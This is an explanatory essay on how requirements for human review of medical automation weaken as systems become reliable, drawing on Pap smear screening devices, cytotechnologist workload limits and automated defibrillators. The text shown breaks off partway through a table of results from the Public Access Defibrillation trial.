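# How requirements for human review weaken as medical automation becomes reliable

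## What a human in the loop does, and why the role weakens

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each output or action of an automated system before it takes effect. In medicine that person is usually a clinician, and the output may be a reading of a scan, a proposed diagnosis, a dose or a prescription. Medical AI tends to work this way, as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two common versions. In a sequential workflow, the clinician studies the case, then sees the software's output, then decides. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start, so the clinician never forms an opinion without it.

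Doctors' organisations defend human review. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that today "physicians have to be in the loop". Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors had just taken the opposite position in the medical journal JAMA. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that once AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, a physician who stays to correct its errors will probably make care worse. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla, one of Emanuel's co-authors, is a venture capitalist, and *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists protecting doctors' jobs among the reasons for keeping a person involved.

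### The reviewer's jobs

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play and complain that lawmakers rarely specify which one they want. Four roles matter most in medicine.

The most obvious role of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a computer system accuse people of fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed the case, which is less than half the rate but still very high.

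A reviewer may also supply context that the machine lacks. Suppose software estimates the risk of an operation assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can correct it without special skill at checking software. Even if the software becomes more accurate on average, physicians will still need to make such corrections unless somebody gives it the missing facts.

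A clinician who has the time, information and authority to make a decision can fairly be held responsible for it, but one who lacks them may serve as a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues take this term from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who takes the blame without having had the power to prevent the harm. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that the phrase in their title shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and harmful care. Rejecting it, which is called an override, obliges the doctor to document and justify forgoing a biopsy, and harms the patient if the tool was right.

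The last job of the human in the loop is to reassure the patient. Some people think that letting a machine decide a serious matter slights the dignity of the person concerned. A clinician can explain the decision and listen to objections, and even a physician who only delivers the software's result may comfort the patient.

These jobs require different powers. Catching errors requires the ability to change the result, and explaining a decision requires some insight into how the system reached it, but a reviewer can absorb blame just by being present. A clinic's reviewers can therefore stop catching errors while still signing off, taking the blame and providing comfort, and an outsider would see no difference. This is nominal review, which exists on paper but gives the reviewer too little time, information or authority to find errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really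 in the loop?* that much review of medical AI is already symbolic in this way.

### In the loop, on the loop and autonomous

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare this person to a school principal, who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office, rather than to a factory manager who can see the whole floor. In the systems they consider, the AI must recognise difficult cases and pass them to a doctor. They judge AI to be much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams.

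A device is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Someone may still monitor the device in general, so "autonomous" and "on the loop" can describe the same device.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides this range into five levels. The examples below follow one task through all five and do not come from the article.

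| Level | Name | Example: the dose of a blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays the latest clotting test beside the current dose |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software recommends a new dose, and the clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the order, and a clinician must approve it for this patient before release |
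| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software changes the dose by itself within limits that clinicians set beforehand |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software manages the dose over months and adapts its plan as the patient changes |

Each level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, so one product may be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for appointment reminders. The two most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and between A2 and A3, where a human no longer approves each case and so is no longer in the loop. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit and informed, so a clinician who approves a queue of orders without reading them has let the system drift towards A3, even if it is still documented as A2. They treat greater autonomy as optional: A1 or A2 may remain the right level for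 a task indefinitely. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adds that oversight matters most when it comes before an irreversible or high-consequence action.

### Four ways a requirement weakens

A requirement for human review can weaken even if nobody repeals it. The cases in medicine fall into four categories, and one system may fit several.

- A regulator, legislature or hospital formally removes the requirement for some class of cases. This change has a date and an author, so people can argue about it.
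- Review by sampling replaces review of every case: a person checks only a fraction of cases, usually after the action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for trouble across many cases. Sampling can serve the systemic purpose well. It cannot protect a patient whose case nobody drew, or whose case the reviewer reached a week later.
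- The reviewer gets less time per case. A clinician who checks 20 outputs an hour has three minutes for each; at 120 an hour the clinician has thirty seconds. The rule reads the same at both speeds.
- The task passes to a less qualified person, say from a specialist to a generalist or a technician. Sometimes the specialist's training was never necessary. Sometimes it was what made the errors visible.

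Human review can be weakened deliberately and carefully. In staged autonomy, review shrinks step by step as the system meets set conditions, and this may involve any of these four changes. Each step needs a standard, but medicine lacks enough guidance on what the standards should be. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

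### Bainbridge's ironies

Time pressure and cost explain part of the weakening. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave a deeper explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

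Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

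Taking over from an automated system is also hard. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. And the operator lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it manually, but their successors would have no such experience.

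In Bainbridge's most serious irony, a plant's owners install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is hard to see how it can certify the computer's decision. She called this checking "an impossible task". Her remedies included hands-on control for a short period in each shift, simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously. These cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

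Radiologists must respond to every scan, so the half-hour limit on a plant operator watching a quiet dial does not carry over directly to them, but the difficulty with rare events seems to. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to the ordinary work of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their daily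 work than in that session. Both experiments tested the search for targets or disease. Searching for a machine's mistakes is a somewhat different task, but those mistakes are also rare, and they become rarer as the machine improves.

Automation bias and deskilling also affect people who review a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It produces commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. Researchers have measured both effects in clinicians.

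### When review adds more errors than it prevents

Simple arithmetic shows how the value of review changes as a machine improves. If the machine has an error rate *e*, and the reviewer detects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs, then review prevents *e·d* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*)·*f*. This assumes that every detected error is corrected and every wrongful override leads to a wrong decision. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 cases, using invented but plausible rates.

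| *e* | *d* | *f* | Errors without review | Prevented | Added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 50 | 40 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.05% | 40% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 0.05% | 80% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.1 |

With the poorer machine, review removes more than half of the errors. With the better one, the same conscientious reviewer multiplies them about twentyfold. Review breaks even where the errors prevented equal the errors added:

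*e·d* = (1 − *e*)·*f*

Moving the terms in *e* to one side gives *e*(*d* + *f*) = *f*, and so

*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

If reviewers catch 80% of the machine's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs, review does net harm once the machine's error rate falls below about 1.2%. If they catch only 40% of errors, that threshold rises to about 2.4%.

The last row of the table shows that the main problem is wrongful overrides rather than declining vigilance, since even a reviewer who still catches 80% of the rare errors adds far more errors than they prevent. With the better machine and 40% detection, review breaks even only if the reviewer wrongly overrides about one correct output in 5,000. Clinicians who disagree that rarely have almost stopped disagreeing, and those who never disagree score zero on both *d* and *f* because they add no errors and catch none. The JAMA essay's prediction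 therefore depends on reviewers continuing to override correct outputs at roughly their present rate, which training might lower. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but also that many of the doctors in such studies had never used an advanced system before.

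The model leaves out a lot, starting with differences in how serious errors are. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. If each error that review prevents does *k* times the harm of each error it adds, the break-even point becomes *e* = *f* / (*kd* + *f*). In the table's second row, review prevents as much harm as it adds once *k* reaches about 50. That ratio is high but believable where the machine's mistake can kill and the reviewer's wastes an afternoon. Where a wrongful override withholds a treatment the patient needed, *k* may be close to one.

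Failures may also cluster. An average error rate of 0.05% over a year could come from a machine that makes no mistakes on 364 days and is wrong in 18% of cases on the remaining day, perhaps after a faulty update. At 1,000 cases a day, a reviewer with 80% detection would prevent about 146 errors on the bad day and add some 3,600 over the rest of the year. So the possibility of a sudden breakdown is a weak argument for having a person approve every case, but a much better one for having a monitor who watches for unusual runs of results and has the authority to switch the machine off. Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases that a very good machine gets wrong, which would lower *d* further.

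The error rate *e* also changes over time. Gaube and colleagues list this drift in a model's performance among the main difficulties of overseeing AI, and a hospital can apply the break-even formula only if it knows its current error rate. Human review is one way to estimate that rate, but it is slow when errors are rare. At the better machine's error rate, a person who checks a tenth of the cases and detects 40% of the errors in them would find one error per 50,000 cases the machine handles. If the machine became ten times worse, the reviewer would find one per 5,000 cases, and a small clinic might take years to see that many.

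The arithmetic also leaves out deterrence. Developers may take more care if they know a clinician will examine each output and can reject it, but that benefit would appear as a lower *e* and would not be counted as an effect of review. The complaint of Toro-Tobon and colleagues suggests the opposite effect, because a developer who can count on the doctor to take the blame has less reason to fix the software.

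## Pap smear screening: slides that no person reads

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A laboratory stains the cells on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope for cancer and precancerous changes. Suspicious slides go to a pathologist. *Smear Campaign* (1996), an account of the industry in the trade magazine In Vivo, reports that deaths from cervical cancer in the United States fell by more than 70% after screening began in the years following the Second World War. But the search is tedious, and serious abnormalities are easy to miss because they are rare.

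In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed cut-rate "Pap mills". Some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day (Paxton 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under the CLIA rules, a cytotechnologist may examine no more than 100 slides by hand in a working day of at least eight hours. Laboratory staff must also reread at least 10% of the slides that the first reader called negative. They originally chose this sample at random, so a missed cancer had about a 90% chance of not being reread.

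### From rechecking slides to clearing them

NeoPath wanted to fully automate Pap smear screening with a machine called AutoPap. In Vivo reports that the company settled at first for a smaller role because the policies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept changing. The FDA approved AutoPap on 29 September 1995 for rechecking only. The agency's notice, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), restricts the machine to slides that a cytotechnologist has already classified as normal, so a person still read every slide. AutoPap scanned all the normal slides and picked out the most suspicious for a second human reading, replacing the random 10% sample. NeoPath claimed that this found up to five times as many missed abnormalities.

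Laboratory directors complained that they had to pay for the new machines while still doing all their existing work, and In Vivo observed that only a fully automated system could save money directly. In June 1996 NeoPath asked the FDA to let AutoPap read slides first and clear some without human review.

The FDA's advisory panel on pathology devices recommended against this in September 1996. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* records that the panel wanted prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review by cytologists. NeoPath amended its application the following August with data from about 31,500 slides, a figure from Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved the application on 5 May.

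Under the new terms, described in the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review. The laboratory filed those slides as normal, so AutoPap was an autonomous device for them.

Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* describes how AutoPap ranks slides to decide which to clear. A video microscope scans the specimen at low power to build a three-dimensional map, computers analyse the image of each field, and algorithms score the slide by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. Out of 1,000 slides, the laboratory can archive the 250 with the lowest scores. Cytotechnologists read the other 750, and at least 150 slides get a second reading. This takes about 900 human readings, compared with roughly 1,100 under the old system, in which people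 read every slide once and a tenth of the negatives twice. AutoPap therefore removed less than a fifth of the readings and moved some of the rest towards the slides most likely to show disease.

The new evidence came from a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) explains that each slide was screened twice. The first screening followed normal practice, in which a person read every slide and a random 10% were rechecked. The second used the AutoPap process, in which the cytotechnologist also saw the slide's ranking score. When the two results differed, a further review determined the correct one. The AutoPap process identified more of the abnormal slides, both at the lowest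 threshold of abnormality and at the next one up, with fewer false alarms. Oncology NEWS International reports 33% more abnormal findings, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed.

This was good evidence that women as a group would be better off, but weaker evidence about the slides in the bottom quarter, because Wilbur and colleagues compared two whole workflows. Better targeting of the second reading could have made up for some disease missed in the unread slides. Only slides on which the workflows disagreed went to further review, so an abnormal slide that both classified as normal counted as a success for both.

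The FDA kept other safeguards besides the 25% cap and the second readings. Laboratories had to keep slides they designated "high risk" out of the automated process. These included slides from women with a previous abnormal result, an HIV infection or bleeding after menopause, and any that a doctor had flagged for special handling. AutoPap also rejected slides it classified as unsatisfactory. Trained staff had to operate the machine under the direct supervision of a qualified person. The change appealed to big laboratories, and NeoPath signed a contract to supply SmithKline Beecham's chain with enough machines for all of its automated Pap work.

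### Twenty-two fields of view

TriPath Imaging later sold AutoPap under the name FocalPoint. A rival company, Cytyc, still had a person review every slide but reduced how much of each slide that person had to examine. Its ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in June 2003, scans a slide and selects the 22 small areas, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. An automated microscope then shows each field to the cytotechnologist. If all 22 appear normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. If any field looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist must review the whole slide, which has about 120 fields.

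Cytyc chose the number of fields on little evidence. The FDA's *ThinPrep Imaging System* (2003), a summary of the data behind the approval, describes how two cytotechnologists read 208 slides by hand and then again with different numbers of fields. One missed three of 18 abnormal cases by hand, four with 15 fields, two with 20 and five with 25. The other missed none by hand, three with 15 fields, one with 20 and two with 25. Seeing more of a slide should not make people miss more cases, so much of the variation was probably chance. Cytyc picked 20 fields and added two that show clusters of cells.

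In the much larger main trial, cytotechnologists at four laboratories read slides from 9,550 women both with the imager and by hand, at least 48 days apart. They detected 82.0% of the abnormal slides with the imager and 75.6% by hand. For high-grade changes, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, the figures were 79.9% and 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The daily limit came from the same trial, but the data behind it were poor. Eight cytotechnologists recorded how many slides they read and for how long, and the company scaled their hourly rates up to an eight-hour day. The FDA's summary therefore lists one who screened for an average of 4.2 hours a day as averaging 230 slides a day, with a best day of 320, although nobody had actually read that many. The FDA set the limit at 200, double the limit for reading by hand.

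Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explained the method on the FDA's behalf. Analysts took a rate at the 85th to 90th percentile, made no allowance for breaks, and excluded data from any cytotechnologist whose accuracy fell. Faison defended the extrapolation as a way to find an upper limit and said it should not determine ordinary daily workloads.

Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a professional task force on the subject, calculated how much time the limit would leave a cytotechnologist to examine each field of view. Reading 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds and the computer records take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the cytotechnologist would have 8.9 seconds per field.

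### What happened when screeners sped up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of reading speed at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three cytotechnologists with different levels of experience read 9,667 slides on the ThinPrep imager over eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15% more, stressing that this was an expectation, not a quota. Colleagues outside the study reread every slide.

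| | Usual pace | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in the false-negative rate is based on 11 missed slides in the first period and 21 in the last, and is not statistically significant on those raw counts (P = 0.08). It becomes significant assuming that rereading catches only about 30% of misses, as an earlier study estimated. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the share of abnormal slides in the last period, since the three individual counts add up to 8.6% rather than 8.3%. But other evidence is consistent with the rise. Among slides with mildly atypical cells, the share that tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that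 the screeners were passing more doubtful slides as normal.

In interviews, the three said they had begun to ignore subtle clues that would usually have prompted a full review. Two used a timer to keep pace. At times they could not tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they could not keep up the pace routinely.

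Three people at one laboratory are a small sample, but a second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three cytotechnologists on a FocalPoint system, which also shows selected fields. Elsheikh's presentation reports that their workload rose from 77 slides a day to 114, while they halved their rate of full reviews and called a third fewer slides abnormal. Elsheikh (2015) also describes a review of the ThinPrep studies that may explain why those studies disagree about accuracy. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference. Between 60 and 103, the imager helped people find more high-grade disease, but that benefit disappeared above 103.

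### From ceiling to target

Laboratories had meanwhile disagreed about how to count. The original instructions let them count each slide on the imager once, whether or not it needed a full review. Faison showed why this was wrong. The manual limit of 100 slides in 480 minutes allows 4.8 minutes per slide. In Cytyc's trial, 22% of slides needed a full review, which would be 44 in a day of 200. If *t* is the time needed to view the selected fields, then

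200*t* + 44 × 4.8 = 480

and *t* is about 1.35 minutes. A slide that also needs a full review takes about 6.15 minutes. A cytotechnologist who had to review half of 200 slides in full would therefore need 750 minutes, or twelve and a half hours, to do what the instructions treated as one day's work.

Measured in manual slides, the two tasks come to 0.28 and 1.28. The FDA rounded both figures up. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, which it issued in July 2010, counts a slide as 0.5 if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields, 1 for a full manual review, and 1.5 for both. The day's total may not exceed 100. Someone who reads 120 slides by fields only and 20 with both has examined 140 slides, which count as

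120 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 90

and may read another 20 by fields only.

This did tighten the limit, but a cytotechnologist who never asks for a full review can still read 200 slides. Each full review after a look at the fields uses as much of the allowance as two more slides read by fields only. That gives a person under pressure to read many slides a reason not to look further, and the screeners in Indianapolis had gained speed partly by doing fewer full reviews. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, saw some merit in the complaint that the count penalises people for finding abnormalities.

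The FDA also warned that the limit was never meant to be a performance target. CLIA requires each laboratory to set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist, based on performance, and to reassess it every six months. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their limit. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton of rumours that some owners would not let staff go home until they had finished 200 slides, though she knew of nobody who did this. Elsheikh describes a subtler practice, in which laboratories give each person an "expectation". This does not usually count as an illegal quota, because it varies from person to person and sets no compulsory minimum.

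It is hard to say how often laboratories pushed people towards the limit. Elsheikh cites a survey of 31 laboratories in which 12% of those outside hospitals averaged more than 120 slides a day, and no hospital laboratory averaged more than 100. But the large commercial laboratories, where the pressure was probably greatest, barely took part. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limit. When he found a breach with his calculator, the laboratory was completely surprised.

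Elsheikh's task force, which the American Society of Cytopathology had set up in 2009, published its own limits in 2011. It recommended that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count and spend no more than seven hours a day on screening. It also recommended that at least 15% of slides get a full review, or a share equal to twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. The main professional societies endorsed the recommendations.

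The Indianapolis results, converted to the FDA's count, show why the task force wanted a limit below the federal 100 a day. When the three screeners' workload rose from about 66 a day to about 83, their accuracy fell, even though they were still well under the federal limit. The task force's figure of 70 lies between those two workloads.

Some states have stricter rules. Paxton reports a limit of 80 slides a day in California, and New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, allows no exceptions to its limit of 80 gynaecological slides. The federal limit of 100, originally based on expert opinion, was still in place when Gutierrez (2016), an FDA official, presented a government study that had timed 102 cytotechnologists in *Cytology Workload Issues*. Gutierrez proposed that the imaging system calculate each person's weights from their recent work.

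### The MAVARIC trial

The British trial *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested both automation that guides a reader and automation that replaces one. The researchers collected 73,266 samples from women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009, and randomly assigned about a third to manual reading only. Staff read each of the remaining slides both by hand and with either the ThinPrep or the FocalPoint imaging system, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same slides. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so no woman's care depended on the machine alone.

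Screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or more serious precancer, and 5% less sensitive for severe precancer. Finding each case cost almost the same, about £2,900 with automation and £2,800 without, because spending on equipment offset the savings in staff time. In most of the missed cases, the machine displayed the abnormal cells but the screener didn't recognise them. Screeners also said the assisted work was more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting the machines.

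An Australian study of 55,164 women had a more favourable result. Imaging Technology News reports that the ThinPrep imager found 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 women than the conventional Pap test. But the imager read slides prepared from liquid samples, a newer method, so the gain may have come partly from better slides. MAVARIC used only liquid-based slides, so it is the fairer test of the imaging itself.

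Kitchener and colleagues assessed the "no further review" function separately and reached a different conclusion. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no human reading, and those slides accounted for only 3.1% of the moderate or more serious precancer detected in the trial. If precancer of that severity was as common among the FocalPoint slides as in the whole trial, about one in 480 of the cleared slides came from a woman who had it, compared with one in 55 of the others. The researchers called the function very reliable, and more so for routine screening samples. The function also saved money, even if laboratories kept some form of quick manual check.

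So a machine that cleared slides by itself did well in a trial where people looking at machine-selected fields did badly. The 8% and the 3.1% are not strictly comparable, because the first is a net difference across two brands and the second is a share of all detected cases for one brand. FocalPoint also had a much easier task, because it had to find only the most obviously normal fifth of the slides and could leave the rest to people. Its error rate of one in 480 (about 0.2%) was well below the 1.2% break-even rate calculated earlier for a fairly good reviewer, but a human reading would still be worthwhile if missing a precancer does more than about six times the harm of a false alarm.

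The National Health Service's cancer screening programme then approved "no further review" based on MAVARIC, although the trial's recommendation against assisted reading still stood. LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011) reported the approval, using information from Source BioScience, a supplier with a commercial interest in the system. If every laboratory had used the function at its maximum of 25%, it could have cleared about 900,000 of the more than 3.6 million tests that England and Wales processed each year.

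### HPV testing and the Genius system

Testing for human papillomavirus (HPV) soon made many of these slides unnecessary. Nearly all cervical cancer results from infection with certain types of HPV, and a laboratory can detect the virus's DNA without looking at cells. In April 2014 the FDA approved Roche's test as a first-line screen for women aged 25 and over, according to the FDA's *COBAS HPV TEST* (2014). The test covers 14 high-risk types of the virus, and software analyses its signals. A cytotechnologist then needs to examine cells only from some of the women who test positive. England's screening programme made HPV testing its first step in 2019. Cytotechnologists and the machines that helped them had fewer slides to examine, and a greater share of those slides came from women already known to be at risk, whose slides AutoPap's original terms would have excluded.

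Hologic, which had taken over Cytyc, continued to develop the imaging approach. In early 2024 the FDA authorised its Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which digitises the whole slide. An AI algorithm selects the cells of greatest interest and displays them in a gallery, and a cytotechnologist or pathologist must review the images and interpret the case. Genius has no equivalent of "no further review", so the FDA has given it less autonomy than it gave AutoPap in 1998.

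## Defibrillators and insulin pumps: devices that act without asking

A laboratory can set a Pap smear slide aside for another reading at little risk to the patient, but some treatments cannot wait. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the person dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores a working rhythm. Engineers built defibrillators that analyse the rhythm automatically, so that a shock no longer depends on finding somebody who can read a heart trace. In type 1 diabetes, human review is impractical because the person needs insulin day and night, and nobody can approve a new dose every few minutes for life.

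### How a defibrillator classifies a rhythm

An automated external defibrillator (AED) records the heart's electrical signal through adhesive pads on the chest. Its software checks whether the rhythm is one that a shock can correct. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation (VF) and rapid ventricular tachycardia, a racing beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A normal rhythm needs no shock, and a flat line (asystole) does not respond to one.

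*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) sets out the American Heart Association's definitions and accuracy goals. A trace counts as clear VF if its waves exceed 200 microvolts, and as asystole if they stay below 100 microvolts for more than four seconds. An AED should recommend a shock for more than 90% of VF traces. It should withhold one for more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other non-shockable rhythms. The association published these goals in 1997 and, according to HMP Global Learning Network, did not change them when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005. The permitted error rate is ten times higher for missing VF than for shocking a normal rhythm. That makes sense because a conventional AED checks the rhythm again every two minutes and can correct a miss.

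Didon and colleagues tested a newer design with the Paris Fire Brigade. The device first analyses five seconds of signal while nobody touches the patient. Once it has recommended a shock, it analyses the rhythm during chest compressions, in 16-second stretches. If it detects a shockable rhythm, rescuers pause for a five-second confirmation. Three emergency physicians later read the recordings from 285 patients. The device had recommended a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of ventricular fibrillation, and wrongly recommended one in 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. The manufacturer, Schiller, employs some of the researchers. Only 16 of the traces showed a normal rhythm, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a bystander attached the pads to someone who had only fainted. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, includes 114 normal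 traces. The device studied classified all of them correctly but missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms.

A fully automatic AED delivers the shock itself, whereas a semi-automatic one needs somebody to trigger it, according to *Network of Automated External Defibrillators in Poland before the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*. The person who presses the button is formally in the loop, but a bystander who cannot read the heart trace has no basis for disagreeing with the device's diagnosis. The bystander can still see that the patient has collapsed and that nobody is touching them.

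Users also make mistakes. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* examined 132 errors in the field in Boston. In 130, a patient with a shockable rhythm received no shock, and in the other two, a patient received an unnecessary shock. The researchers attributed 70 errors to the operator and 55 to the device.

### From clinics to shopping centres

The first AEDs, in the early 1980s, were used only in clinical settings, according to *Racial and Geographic Disparities in Automated External Defibrillator Use During EMS Encounters*. Ambulance crews, police officers, casino guards and airline staff began using them later. The medical reason, according to *Treating critical supraventricular and ventricular arrhythmias*, is that resuscitation succeeds more often when the first shock comes earlier, whoever delivers it. Japan began certifying a new grade of ambulance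 technician for emergency tasks in 1992. *Task-shift Model in Pre-hospital Care and Standardized Nationwide Data Collection in Japan* counts sales of public AEDs from 2004.

Some of the best early evidence on the timing of shocks came from Las Vegas casinos. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, reports that 74% of patients there survived if they received a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49% if they received it later.

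These figures change the arithmetic of review. The earlier formula weighed the errors that a reviewer prevents (*e·d*) against those that the reviewer adds, (1 − *e*)·*f*. In an emergency, patients can also die while waiting for a correct decision. If *w* is the share of patients lost to the wait, review helps only when

*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f* + *w*

For a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and adds none, this reduces to *e* > *w*. If finding the reviewer delays the shock beyond three minutes, the casino figures put *w* at about 25%. The Paris device missed about 5% of VF. Waiting for the perfect reviewer would then lose five lives for each one saved, and probably more, since a device that misses VF once usually gets another chance. The casino comparison was not randomised, and patients who got late shocks may have been worse off in other ways. But the delay would have to do only a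 fifth as much harm as those figures suggest for the perfect reviewer to save as many lives as the wait lost.

### The Public Access Defibrillation trial

In *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004) tested whether volunteers with no medical duties could use AEDs safely. They recruited 993 "community units", such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, in 24 North American regions. Volunteers in all the units learned to recognise a cardiac arrest, call an ambulance and perform CPR, and those in half the units also had AEDs. More than 19,000 volunteers took part between 2000 and 2003.

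| | CPR only | CPR and AED |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 107 | 128 |
| Shocked with an AED before the ambulance crew's | 2 | 44 |
| Average minutes from emergency call to first rhythm check | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Survivors to hospital discharge | 15 | 30 |
| Survivors in residential buildings | 1 | 1 |

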